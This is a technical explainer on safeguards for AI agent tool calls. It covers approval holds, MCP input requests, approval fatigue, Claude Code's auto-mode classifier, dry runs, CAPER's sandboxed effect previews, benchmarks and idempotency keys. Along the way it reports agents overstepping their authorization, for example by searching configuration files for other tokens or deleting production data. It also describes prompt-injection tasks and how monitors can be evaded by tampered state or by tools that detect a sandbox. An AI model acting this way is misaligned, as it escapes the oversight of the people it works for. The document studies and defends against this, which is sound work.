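IBM's open-source agent CUGA implements this hold, as Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026) describe in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*. CUGA looks for calls to sensitive tools in the code it has written, pauses execution if it finds one, and resumes after explicit approval. An operator can also configure automatic approval. The researchers measured gains with several kinds of policy, but these are little evidence for the hold's effect because they attribute the gains to other parts of the system.

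### What one approval should cover

The reviewer has approved a $120 refund on one charge. If the gateway records this as "refunds approved for this conversation", the agent could then send a call for $360 and the gateway would forward it. The approval should therefore include a digest of the tool's name and all the arguments, a short string that changes if any of them changes. The gateway recomputes the digest before forwarding a call and refuses the call if the two digests differ. This check matters less when the gateway forwards its own stored copy of the call, but in some designs the client sends the call again after the approval.

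The approval should also name the caller and work only once. If it could be reused, the agent could send the approved call twice and the customer would get $240. The gateway has to check the approval and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies of the gateway could both accept it.

Approvals should expire because the facts behind them can change. For example, an employee may send a customer a replacement an hour after a reviewer approves a refund. Evaluating the policy again would reveal a change in the balance, but not the replacement. Two time limits help, such as one working day for the reviewer to answer and ten minutes for the gateway to use the approval.

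If nobody answers within the first limit, the refund should fail. The gateway can remind the reviewer or ask a second one before then, but silence must never count as approval. Otherwise, every large refund would go out automatically whenever the reviewers were busy. The agent should tell the customer that the review has not taken place, not that the shop has refused the refund.

Repeated approvals shouldn't turn into a permanent rule either. Twenty approved refunds of $120 might show that the limit is too low, or that the reviewer has stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If the shop wants to raise its limit, it should edit the policy.

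### How an MCP server asks for input

MCP recommends that a person always be able to deny tool calls. Its July 2026 revision also changed how a server asks a question in the middle of a call. Servers used to send the question while the original call stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with two separate requests:

1. The client sends the tool call.
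2. The server ends that request with a result of type `input_required`, which contains its question.
3. The client puts the question to its user.
4. The client sends the original call again with a new request ID and the answer.
5. The server completes the call or asks again.

For the refund, the result in the second step could look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
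    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "approval": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Refund $120 of charge ch_1042?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approved": { "type": "boolean" } },
            "required": ["approved"]
          }
        }
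      }
    },
    "requestState": "PROTECTED_STATE"
  }
}
```

The second request repeats the tool's name and arguments and adds two fields:

```json
{
  "inputResponses": {
    "approval": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "approved": true }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "PROTECTED_STATE"
}
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the action can be "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Cancel" means that the user made no explicit choice, perhaps because they closed the window. With a form like this one, "accept" means only that the user submitted it. The server must also read the `approved` field, or it would pay out even when the user had submitted that field as "false".

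The server can put what it needs to resume the call into `requestState`, a string that the client is supposed to return unchanged. Any copy of the server can then handle the second request. But a malicious client could edit the string. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, describes a server that asks before deleting three files. If the state is unprotected, the client can change the recorded step to "already confirmed" and substitute another file.

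The specification therefore requires servers to protect the state's integrity wherever it influences authorization or business logic. It also recommends including the caller's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the important arguments. These measures don't prevent the state from being used twice, so a server that needs single use has to keep its own record. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, protection is optional in the Ruby library, and without it the developer who writes the handler has to protect the state.

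Some clients can't ask such questions, and a server must not send one to a client that hasn't declared support. Körbächer recommends a clean refusal in that case. Supabase, a database provider, plans to use the mechanism to confirm queries that would delete data, according to Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026).

The mechanism suits a programmer using a coding agent, but it could go badly wrong for the refund, because the client's user in a support chat may be the customer, who would approve the $120. The shop needs the answer from an employee who has logged in to a separate review page. The gateway could return `requestState` without a question and let the client try again later. For a wait of several hours, though, MCP's Tasks extension is probably a better fit, because the server returns a handle that the client can use to check on progress.

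### What approval rates show about attention

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them after seeing too many. The most cited figure is from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

That figure alone doesn't show careless review. If 7% of an agent's proposals are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 93% of all proposals, but someone who rejects about one in fourteen without reading any has about the same approval rate. Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which proposals were bad.

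Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later approval rate of 97%, but says users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People may read plans more closely than routine commands, but plans also contain more to disagree with, so users who read both carefully would still reject more plans.

In a better test described in the same post, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline could be because testers who click quickly are probably more likely to reach 50 prompts.

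The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Even so, they missed six in seven clearly dangerous commands, which suggests they weren't reading carefully.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved every action, a model reviewed the actions for another, and a third wrote rules in advance, assigning "allow", "ask" or "never" to four kinds of consequence.

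The group with its own rules blocked the least, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. Some may have approved the extra actions because they liked them, rather than through inattention, but an "ask" rule still stops an excessive action only if the person rejects it.

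A shop can test its reviewers by occasionally sending them a fake refund that they should reject and that the gateway will never execute. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also monitoring whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same.

### A model in place of the reviewer

Anthropic's response was auto mode, in which a model reviews calls in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a research preview in March, and in August the company announced it as the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The engineering post describes the review as follows:

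1. Tools that only read, and calls covered by the user's narrow permission rules, go ahead. So do edits to files inside the project.
2. For every other call, a classifier (a model that sorts calls into harmful and harmless) makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If it blocks the call, the classifier examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
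4. A blocked call returns to the agent with a reason, so the agent can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user. If no user is present, it stops.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get a call approved, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier can't always determine where a tool call's argument came from, such as the number of a job the agent wants to cancel.

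Auto mode's rules also cover behaviour like that of the PocketOS agent. In one example from Anthropic, an agent ran into an authentication error and searched configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode would block that search.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized:

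| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With both stages, the classifier missed about nine of the 52 actions. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository.

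A company with high-stakes tools could instead send every call that fails the quick decision to a person. It would miss fewer dangerous calls if that person judged them well, but the person would also have to review about 850 harmless calls in every 10,000.

### Which calls should still go to a person

The main argument for automatic review is that many people already skip permission checks. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off. For those users, a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions is a large improvement.

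In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its block rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Adding the testers' rejections would have raised the total only to 943, because they rejected just six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. In Yan's study, by contrast, individual approval did about 6 points better than the model, but that gap is small for a study of its size, and 18 prompts may be too few to cause fatigue.

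The 89% and the 17% also measure different abilities. The commands in the experiment were obviously dangerous, whereas whether an action is overeager depends on what the user meant. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Shall We Approve?* that a classifier can't detect harm hidden in a script that a command runs. They compare auto mode with a reviewer that first observes the command's effects.

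A person is still the better choice for reviewing calls that are rare, irreversible and dependent on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic's engineering post says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and its August post recommends that users review such production changes themselves. If an agent asks twice a year to delete a production database, the reviews take little time and the reviewer won't be tired of such requests.

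Making prompts rare isn't enough, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. They were busy with other work and had to answer each prompt before they could finish it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the reviewer have relevant expertise and not benefit from the output. A refund clerk with time to look at the photo would meet both conditions, although neither Anthropic's experiment nor Yan's tested that arrangement.

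The shop also can't copy auto mode's test of whether the user agreed to the action, because in a support chat the user is often the person who will receive the money. A model could help by checking refunds below $100 and escalating suspicious ones, such as a customer's third claim for a broken lamp in a month, but the clerk should still decide on the $120 refund.

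## What can a dry run show before a call takes effect?

The clerk who reviews the $120 refund sees its expected effect on the screen. If the call goes ahead, the customer gets $120 and the refundable balance of the charge falls from $480 to $360. Subtraction is enough to work that out. It isn't enough for a command that runs a build script somebody else wrote, or for a refund tool that may also cancel the rest of the order. A preview, or dry run, then has to come from one of four places:

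| Type of preview | What runs | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation by the service | The service's own checks | Whether the service would accept the call, and sometimes the result | Everything that happens after acceptance |
| Saved plan | A comparison of the current state with the desired one | What the call would create, change or destroy | Changes by other people after the comparison |
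| Prediction | A language model | What the model expects the tool to do | Behaviour the model doesn't foresee |
| Execution in a snapshot | The real command, in a state that software can restore | What the command did to local files | Effects on other systems |

### Asking the service itself

Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines, has a fairly complete dry run. To change a Kubernetes installation, users send its API server a description of an object, such as a web service that should run in three copies. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a request with `dryRun=All` goes through every normal stage except storage. The server merges the request with any existing version of the object, fills in default values, and runs the admission checks, which can reject or alter the request. It then returns the object it would have stored.

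An older version of this preview ran on the user's own computer. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that this was inadequate because a local run skips the server's validation and admission checks and can't show the defaults and other changes the server would add. The shop has the same problem if its gateway calculates the refund preview. The $360 figure is right only if the payment service has no fee or pending refund that is missing from the gateway's data.

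Even the server's preview does not cover what happens after an object is stored. After a real request, background programs called controllers read the stored object and start the containers. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* recommends the dry run for checking services built on Knative, an extension of Kubernetes, but the Knative project also notes that controllers do not act on it. A configuration can therefore pass the dry run and still describe a program that crashes on startup.

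Some services check much less. The `DryRun` parameter in EC2, AWS's virtual-server service, tests only whether the caller has the required permissions. That wouldn't have helped at PocketOS, where the token had permission to delete the volume. The dry run in AWS's key-management service also detects invalid parameters. Both services return an error even when the real call would succeed, so a gateway has to check the error's name (in EC2, `DryRunOperation` means the check passed) instead of treating every error as a refusal.

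Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service, has had a dry run only since 1 September 2026. Before that, testers checked their permissions by sending requests that they expected to fail, for instance because the payload exceeded a limit. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun"* (2026) points out that if Amazon changed the limit, such a request could succeed and write a record to the production stream.

Suppose the shop's payment service offers a tool named `preview_refund`. For the $120 refund, it could return this:

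```json
{
  "charge_id": "ch_1042",
  "charge_version": 7,
  "refund_cents": 12000,
  "refundable_before_cents": 48000,
  "refundable_after_cents": 36000,
  "other_effects": [],
  "not_checked": ["acceptance by the customer's bank"]
}
```

If the service is right, the empty list of other effects means the rest of the order stays in place. The last field is a reminder to the clerk that the actual call may have a different result from the preview.

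A separate preview tool is safer than a `dry_run` argument on `issue_refund`, because a model that omitted the argument would issue a real refund. Similarly, if a Kubernetes request contains the `dryRun` parameter without a value, the server carries out the change. The gateway should therefore construct the preview request itself. It should also hold the credentials, because Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent with permission to preview a deletion can also perform it.

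### Approving a plan and refusing a stale one

Terraform, a program from HashiCorp, creates and changes cloud infrastructure according to configuration files. Its `plan` command compares the files with a record of what exists and lists the differences. One plan in a HashiCorp tutorial ends with the count "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". The user can save the plan to a file and later have Terraform perform exactly those actions. A gateway could read the count and send a person every plan that would destroy something.

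When Terraform applies a saved plan, it doesn't ask for confirmation (HashiCorp, *Command: apply*) and no longer accepts options for customising the plan (HashiCorp, *terraform apply command*). This is reasonable if somebody has reviewed the plan. But an agent that can both save and apply a plan can skip the review, so the gateway has to control the apply command.

The infrastructure may change between making a plan and applying it. Terraform records the infrastructure as a series of snapshots, each with a "lineage" that identifies the series and a "serial" number that rises with every new snapshot. The plan file contains both values from the snapshot it was based on. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares them with those of the latest snapshot, as a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* explains. If the plan is out of date, Terraform refuses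 to apply it, but the error message doesn't list what has changed. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, a user who got the error after a couple of days was advised to make a fresh plan and compare the text of the two.

This comparison covers only Terraform's own record. If a colleague deletes a server through the cloud provider's website, Terraform creates no new snapshot, and the plan still counts as current.

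Kubernetes has a similar safeguard for individual objects. A client that wants to replace an object sends the version number it last read, and the server returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. The refund can use the same method, because the preview includes the charge's version:

| Event | Charge version | Refundable balance |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service previews the $120 refund | 7 | $480 |
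| Another agent refunds $50 | 8 | $430 |
| The clerk approves the $120 refund | 8 | $430 |
| The gateway sends the refund on condition that the version is still 7 | 8 | $430, because the service refuses |

The gateway then requests a new preview, in which the balance falls from $430 to $310, and shows it to the clerk. The clerk may notice that the $50 was for the same broken item. Rechecking the policy before execution would not have caught this, because the clerk had already approved the $120 and it still fits within the $430 balance. The digest ties the approval to the tool's name and arguments, and the version number also ties it to the state of the charge.

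The payment service has to compare the version and issue the refund in a single step. If the gateway reads the version and then sends an ordinary refund, the charge can still change in the fraction of a second between the two. A fresh read may also be out of date. AWS warns that the result of one EC2 command may not be immediately visible to the commands that follow. The version check can also cause needless refusals, for example when an employee adds a note to the charge, which raises its version. Comparing only the balance would avoid these refusals but miss other changes, such as a dispute the customer has opened with the bank.

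### Running a command to find out what it does

A shell command usually has no service to validate it and no plan to approve. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. `make` reads its instructions from the project's Makefile. In one workspace, `make clean` deletes only the `build/` folder, which the second `make` recreates. In another, it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which of these it will do.

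A language model could try to predict a call's effects. ToolEmu, a 2024 system for testing agents, had a language model emulate tool calls so that researchers could look for risky behaviour. Its results depended on what the model expected a tool to do, so this kind of emulation may miss an unexpected command in a Makefile.

The alternative is to run the command and look. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues, from Singapore Management University, published a system called CAPER (for "consequence-aware permission") that does this for every shell command an agent proposes:

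1. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there under `strace`, a program that records system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes or use the network. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
3. Ordinary code condenses the recording into a short effects report.
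4. A language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps its new state and the agent gets the output. If the approver blocks it, CAPER discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot, and gives the agent the reason along with an instruction to find a safer way.

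An allowed command runs only once, because the preview is also the execution. This leaves no time for the workspace to change between them, as there is between saving a plan and applying it.

The report is necessary because the raw recording is mostly noise, such as a program loading its libraries. On typical tasks, the median size is 62.5 KB for the recording and 0.9 KB for the report. The report lists lasting changes to files (with the changed text, if the file is small), attempts to connect to other computers, and output. For output and connections, it also names the files the same process had already read. It records any reading of passwords or keys but omits their values.

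A dry run needs to report more than file changes, as one recorded case shows. An agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a project script that supposedly checked dependencies. The script changed no files, but the report showed that it had read `.env`, a file that holds credentials, and then tried to connect to three outside addresses. The approver blocked the command.

### An agent that reviews its own changes

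CAPER builds on YoloFS, an earlier system described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. YoloFS is a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It stores the agent's changes separately and takes a snapshot after each command. The agent sees a summary of what the command changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit anything. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can also pause such a read and ask the user.

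The developers of YoloFS tested it on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the remaining three, though the user could still have rejected them. In one of them, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took the deletion for a normal part of deployment.

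In a second test with 112 ordinary file tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of prompts per task from 0.9 to 0.4. The agent completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it.

YoloFS relies on the agent to judge the effects of a command it has just chosen. CAPER uses a separate model to judge them and makes the decision before the agent continues.

### The two benchmarks

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, built 716 tasks in which an agent works on a software project in a container. The user's requests look reasonable, but each task contains a way to do harm. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell:

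- In 275 tasks, a file or a tool's output contains malicious instructions.
- In 174 tasks, nobody is attacking, but the agent can choose a dangerous shortcut, such as opening a folder to every user to get rid of a permission error.
- In 233 tasks, something in the workspace shows that the request is dangerous. A user may ask for a database reset, for instance, when the configuration shows that the database is in production.

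The benchmark applies rules to the commands and their effects to decide whether a run was harmful. A model also reviews the run, and it can add violations but can't overrule the rules. In the original test of 13 models, Hu and colleagues found harm in 55% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 85% (DeepSeek-R1) of runs, excluding runs in which the model was unable to do the task. Warnings in the workspace had little effect, and the tasks that depended on them had the highest rate of harm, at 82.5% across all models.

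Wu and colleagues found that some of SABER's rules raised false alarms. One rule treated a search for the text "scp" as if the agent had run `scp`, a program that copies files to other computers. They corrected these rules and applied them to every system. Because they also counted all tasks, their rates are much lower than the original ones and can't be compared with them. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate, for example, is 79.6% in the first paper and 52.7% in the second.

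SABER has no harmless versions of its tasks, so it can't be used to measure how often an approver blocks a command needlessly. To measure this, Wu and colleagues created YoloFS-Ext from 13 of the YoloFS projects. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The harmful code may be in a readable script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Every dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless tool code, so an approver that blocks the tool in the twin has made a mistake.

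### What the tests found

The researchers compared CAPER with six existing systems. CARE checks commands against fixed rules and sends unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that classify text as safe or unsafe. The other two are YoloFS and Claude Code's auto mode. Every comparison used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

| System | SABER: harm | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: dangerous tasks completed safely | YoloFS-Ext: safe twins blocked |
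|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

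The systems that judge text did little better than no approval. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext, so it had no false blocks. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the commands there but stopped the harmful one in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. More tasks ended in harm with TS-Guard than without it. It may have blocked the commands that the agent would otherwise have used to inspect the tool.

The comparison between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code is the most informative, because both used the same agent and the same approver model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER reduced harm on YoloFS-Ext from 62.7% to 6.9%. But this comparison doesn't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the researchers replaced the classifier's model.

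YoloFS probably deserves a better score than it got. The researchers reproduced its summaries and undo commands, but no user reviewed the changes at the end, and nothing paused the agent before it read a secret. Their results still show the weakness of leaving the judgment to the agent. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, only 3 of the 66 in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

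CAPER's low rate of harm on SABER came partly from the agent doing less. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without approval. Safe refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%, which kept the overall rate of safe outcomes level. CAPER blocked nearly a quarter of all commands on SABER and at least one command in 79% of the tasks. Some of those blocks were surely mistaken, but the 1.0% figure doesn't include them because it covers only the twins in YoloFS-Ext.

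The advantage also varied by type of harm. Of SABER's tasks that involved destroying data, the kind of loss PocketOS suffered, 14.3% ended in harm with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode.

Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds per command. The snapshot and recording added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. With about ten commands per task, the total delay was roughly 40 seconds. The average task cost $0.006 without approval, $0.017 with the approver but no effects report, and $0.019 with both, so most of the extra money goes to the model rather than the preview.

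Each system ran each task once, so the study didn't measure how much the results would vary if the same tasks ran again. The 95% confidence intervals for harm on SABER are 5.0–9.1% for CAPER and 12.2–18.0% for auto mode, so the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of tasks. The researchers also built one of the benchmarks and corrected the other, SABER. Under SABER's original rules, CAPER still had the lowest harm rate, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the best of the six other systems.

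### Predicted effects against observed ones

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the approver needs a real run, or whether a prediction would be enough. A model read the command and the scripts it referred to, up to three levels deep, and predicted the effects. The approver then got this prediction in place of the report:

| What the approver received, besides the command and the conversation | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
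|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm at least as well as observation did. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks out of 102 and could be chance. But with predictions, the approver blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins, the same number as with no information about effects. It blocked every twin in which the tool was a compiled program, because the model couldn't read those, and nearly half of the twins in which the tool was a single readable script.

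A report from a real run doesn't make up for poor judgment by the approver. With a weaker model as the approver, the report reduced the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report's level of detail also matters. Removing the changed text from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, entirely because of tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. A deleted file is obvious in a list of changes, but an overwritten one appears only as a file with a different size.

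The approver did best when it saw only the report and the command, without the user's request. Harm was 1.0%, and the approver blocked no twins. This result may be specific to YoloFS-Ext, where the damaged file is never related to the request. If a user has asked for a deletion, the approver needs to see the request to know the deletion is intended.

### What a snapshot can't cover

CAPER can restore a container, but it can't reverse a refund that has already been sent. If the support agent called `issue_refund` from a container with network access, the payment service would send the $120 before the approver read the report. With the network off, the call would fail, and the report would show only an attempted connection. At PocketOS, CAPER would have held back the deletion request and reported the connection to Railway, and the approver might have blocked it on that basis. But the report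 couldn't have shown what would happen to the backups, which were at Railway.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending calls to remote tools through a proxy that records the request and returns a placeholder answer. The approver can then read the request but can't see what effects it would have. A useful preview has to come from the service that will carry out the call.

CAPER also leaves out tools other than the shell. When an agent edits a file directly, the call shows the change, and the harness allows or blocks it.

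Even a service's own preview may have side effects. *KEP-576*, the design document for Kubernetes' dry run, lists several built-in admission checks that could change something while they run, including the one that enforces resource quotas. The developers had to adapt such checks. Kubernetes can't adapt the external checks that operators add, so the server rejects a dry run unless the configuration of those checks declares that they have no side effects during one. The server relies on that declaration, and if it is wrong, an external check could still send an email or reserve a resource during a dry run.

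A single run shows only what a command did under one set of conditions. A malicious tool might detect that it is running in a sandbox and avoid doing harm there, or spread its damage over several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts this way. CAPER's approver has instructions to look for delayed effects, such as a script that will run at the next commit, but it can only find those that leave a trace in the report.

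A dry run of ordinary software can mislead in the same way. A clean-up script that removes files older than 30 days may delete nothing in a new project and most of the archive a month later. A scheduled job therefore needs a new preview each time it runs.

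## How can a retried call be kept from acting twice?

A preview shows the effect of executing a call once. If the payment service executes the $120 refund twice, the refundable balance falls to $240 instead of $360, and the customer receives $120 too much.

Some operations are safe to repeat. An operation f is idempotent if, for every state x,

```
f(f(x)) = f(x)
```

A call is idempotent if executing it a second time changes nothing further. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, since closing a closed ticket has no effect. A $120 partial refund, f, is not idempotent because each execution subtracts another $120 from whatever remains, so f(480) = 360 but f(f(480)) = 240.

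The formula applies only if nothing happens between the two executions. If a colleague reopens the ticket after the first execution, a delayed repeat closes it again. The formula also covers only what x includes. A help desk that emails the customer each time somebody sets the status will send two emails, even though the status is right. Setting MCP's `idempotentHint` to true doesn't make a tool idempotent.

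### What a timeout leaves unknown

Suppose the gateway sends the refund and gets a timeout. The request may never have reached the payment service, or the service may have paid and the response was lost. The request may also still be in a queue, in which case the service will pay later. A call that makes several refunds may have stopped partway. The gateway receives the same timeout in every case, so the outcome is ambiguous.

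*Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, tells developers to treat the outcome of a request that returns HTTP status 500 (a server error) as indeterminate, because the operation may still have had effects.

A gateway that always retries will pay the refund twice whenever the first request got through, but without a retry the customer gets no refund if that request failed.

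### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key lets the service recognise a repeated request. Over HTTP, the caller usually sends it in a header:

```http
POST /refunds HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Idempotency-Key: "5b0c2f8e-6d1a-4c1e-9a57-2f1f7f3c9d10"

{ "charge_id": "ch_1042", "amount_cents": 12000, "currency": "USD" }
```

If the response to the refund gets lost, the exchange goes like this:

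1. The gateway generates a random key, stores it with the call, and sends both to the payment service.
2. The service finds no record of the key. It records the key, pays $120 and stores its response.
3. The connection drops, and the gateway gets a timeout.
4. The gateway sends the same request again with the same key.
5. The service finds the key, pays nothing, and returns the stored response.

Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose standard behaviour for services that accept such keys:

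| Request | What the service should do |
|---|---|
| New key | Process the refund normally |
| Same key and arguments, after the first request has finished | Respond as though the caller's intended refund is complete, without paying again |
| Same key and arguments, while the first request is still running | Return status 409 (conflict) |
| Same key, but the amount is now $90 | Return status 422 (unprocessable content) |
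| No key, although the service requires one | Return status 400 (bad request) |

To detect changed arguments, the service can store a fingerprint of the first request, such as a checksum of its body. A harmless difference in the retry, such as a new order of the JSON fields, could change the checksum and make the service refuse the call. The gateway should therefore resend its stored copy of the request instead of rebuilding it.

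If a retry is refused because its arguments changed, the gateway shouldn't resend it under a new key. Suppose the $120 refund times out and the agent then proposes $90 instead. If the first request went through, a $90 refund under a new key brings the total to $210. Stripe advises developers to first confirm that the original operation did not succeed and is no longer running.

The proposal is still an IETF working document, not a standard. Its latest version, dated 22 October 2026, changed the rule for retries. In the previous version of *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, Jena and Dalal (2025) said the service should return the earlier result, whether success or error. Under the new wording, the service should return a response consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended. The working group is still discussing this wording.

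Stripe's two API versions handle retries of failed requests differently. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, version 1 stores the first response once execution has begun and returns it to every retry with the same idempotency key, even if it was a 500. A gateway that retries until it succeeds would get the same error for as long as Stripe keeps the key, so it has to look up the refund instead. Stripe recommends attaching an identifier from one's own records to each new object, which makes this lookup easier. Version 2 retries the failed work under the same key and returns an updated response, according to Stripe's *API v2 overview*.

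Keys also expire, after which the service may treat a retry with the old key as a new refund. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its API and recognises repeats for 30 days in version 2. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises repeats for only 30 minutes. If a refund's outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe advises finding out what happened instead of retrying with either the old key or a new one.

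A service may also ignore the key. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume support without checking the service's documentation. The key's name and location vary too. PayPal uses a header called `PayPal-Request-Id`, while Square, another payment company, puts the key in the request body. The gateway needs these details for each tool that changes something.

### Testing agents with lost and delayed requests

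An agent without keys can still check whether the first refund went through before it tries again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) used a benchmark called LIMBO to measure how well this works. LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In a typical task, the agent bills several customers for an invoice and emails the finance team. The benchmark can inject twelve kinds of fault into a call, such as a lost response, a delayed request or a rate limit.

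LIMBO keeps a ledger of everything the services did and compares it with what the task required. An extra charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The study covers nine models and 25,930 episodes, each a single run of a task. Most episodes used a simple harness, and others used GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI.

This is a simulation in a single-author preprint, and Li promises to release the code and data only on publication. The rates below apply to runs in which Li injected a fault, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate calls in ordinary use.

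| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It executed, but the response got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It executed, but the service returned status 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It executed 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

(Li leaves the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its episodes.)

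After a lost response, the frontier models rarely duplicated an action because they usually checked whether the first call had taken effect before retrying. If it had, they stopped. Giving up doesn't explain the low duplication rate, because when the request had never executed, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and duplicated something in 0.6%.

The models took this care partly because the prompt included an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, the rate of duplicates from faults that a check can resolve rose from 4% to 7% among frontier models and from 29% to 51% among weaker ones.

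When the request was delayed, the same check misled the agents because the request hadn't taken effect yet. The duplicate rate in these cases ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, though the margins of error for single models are wide.

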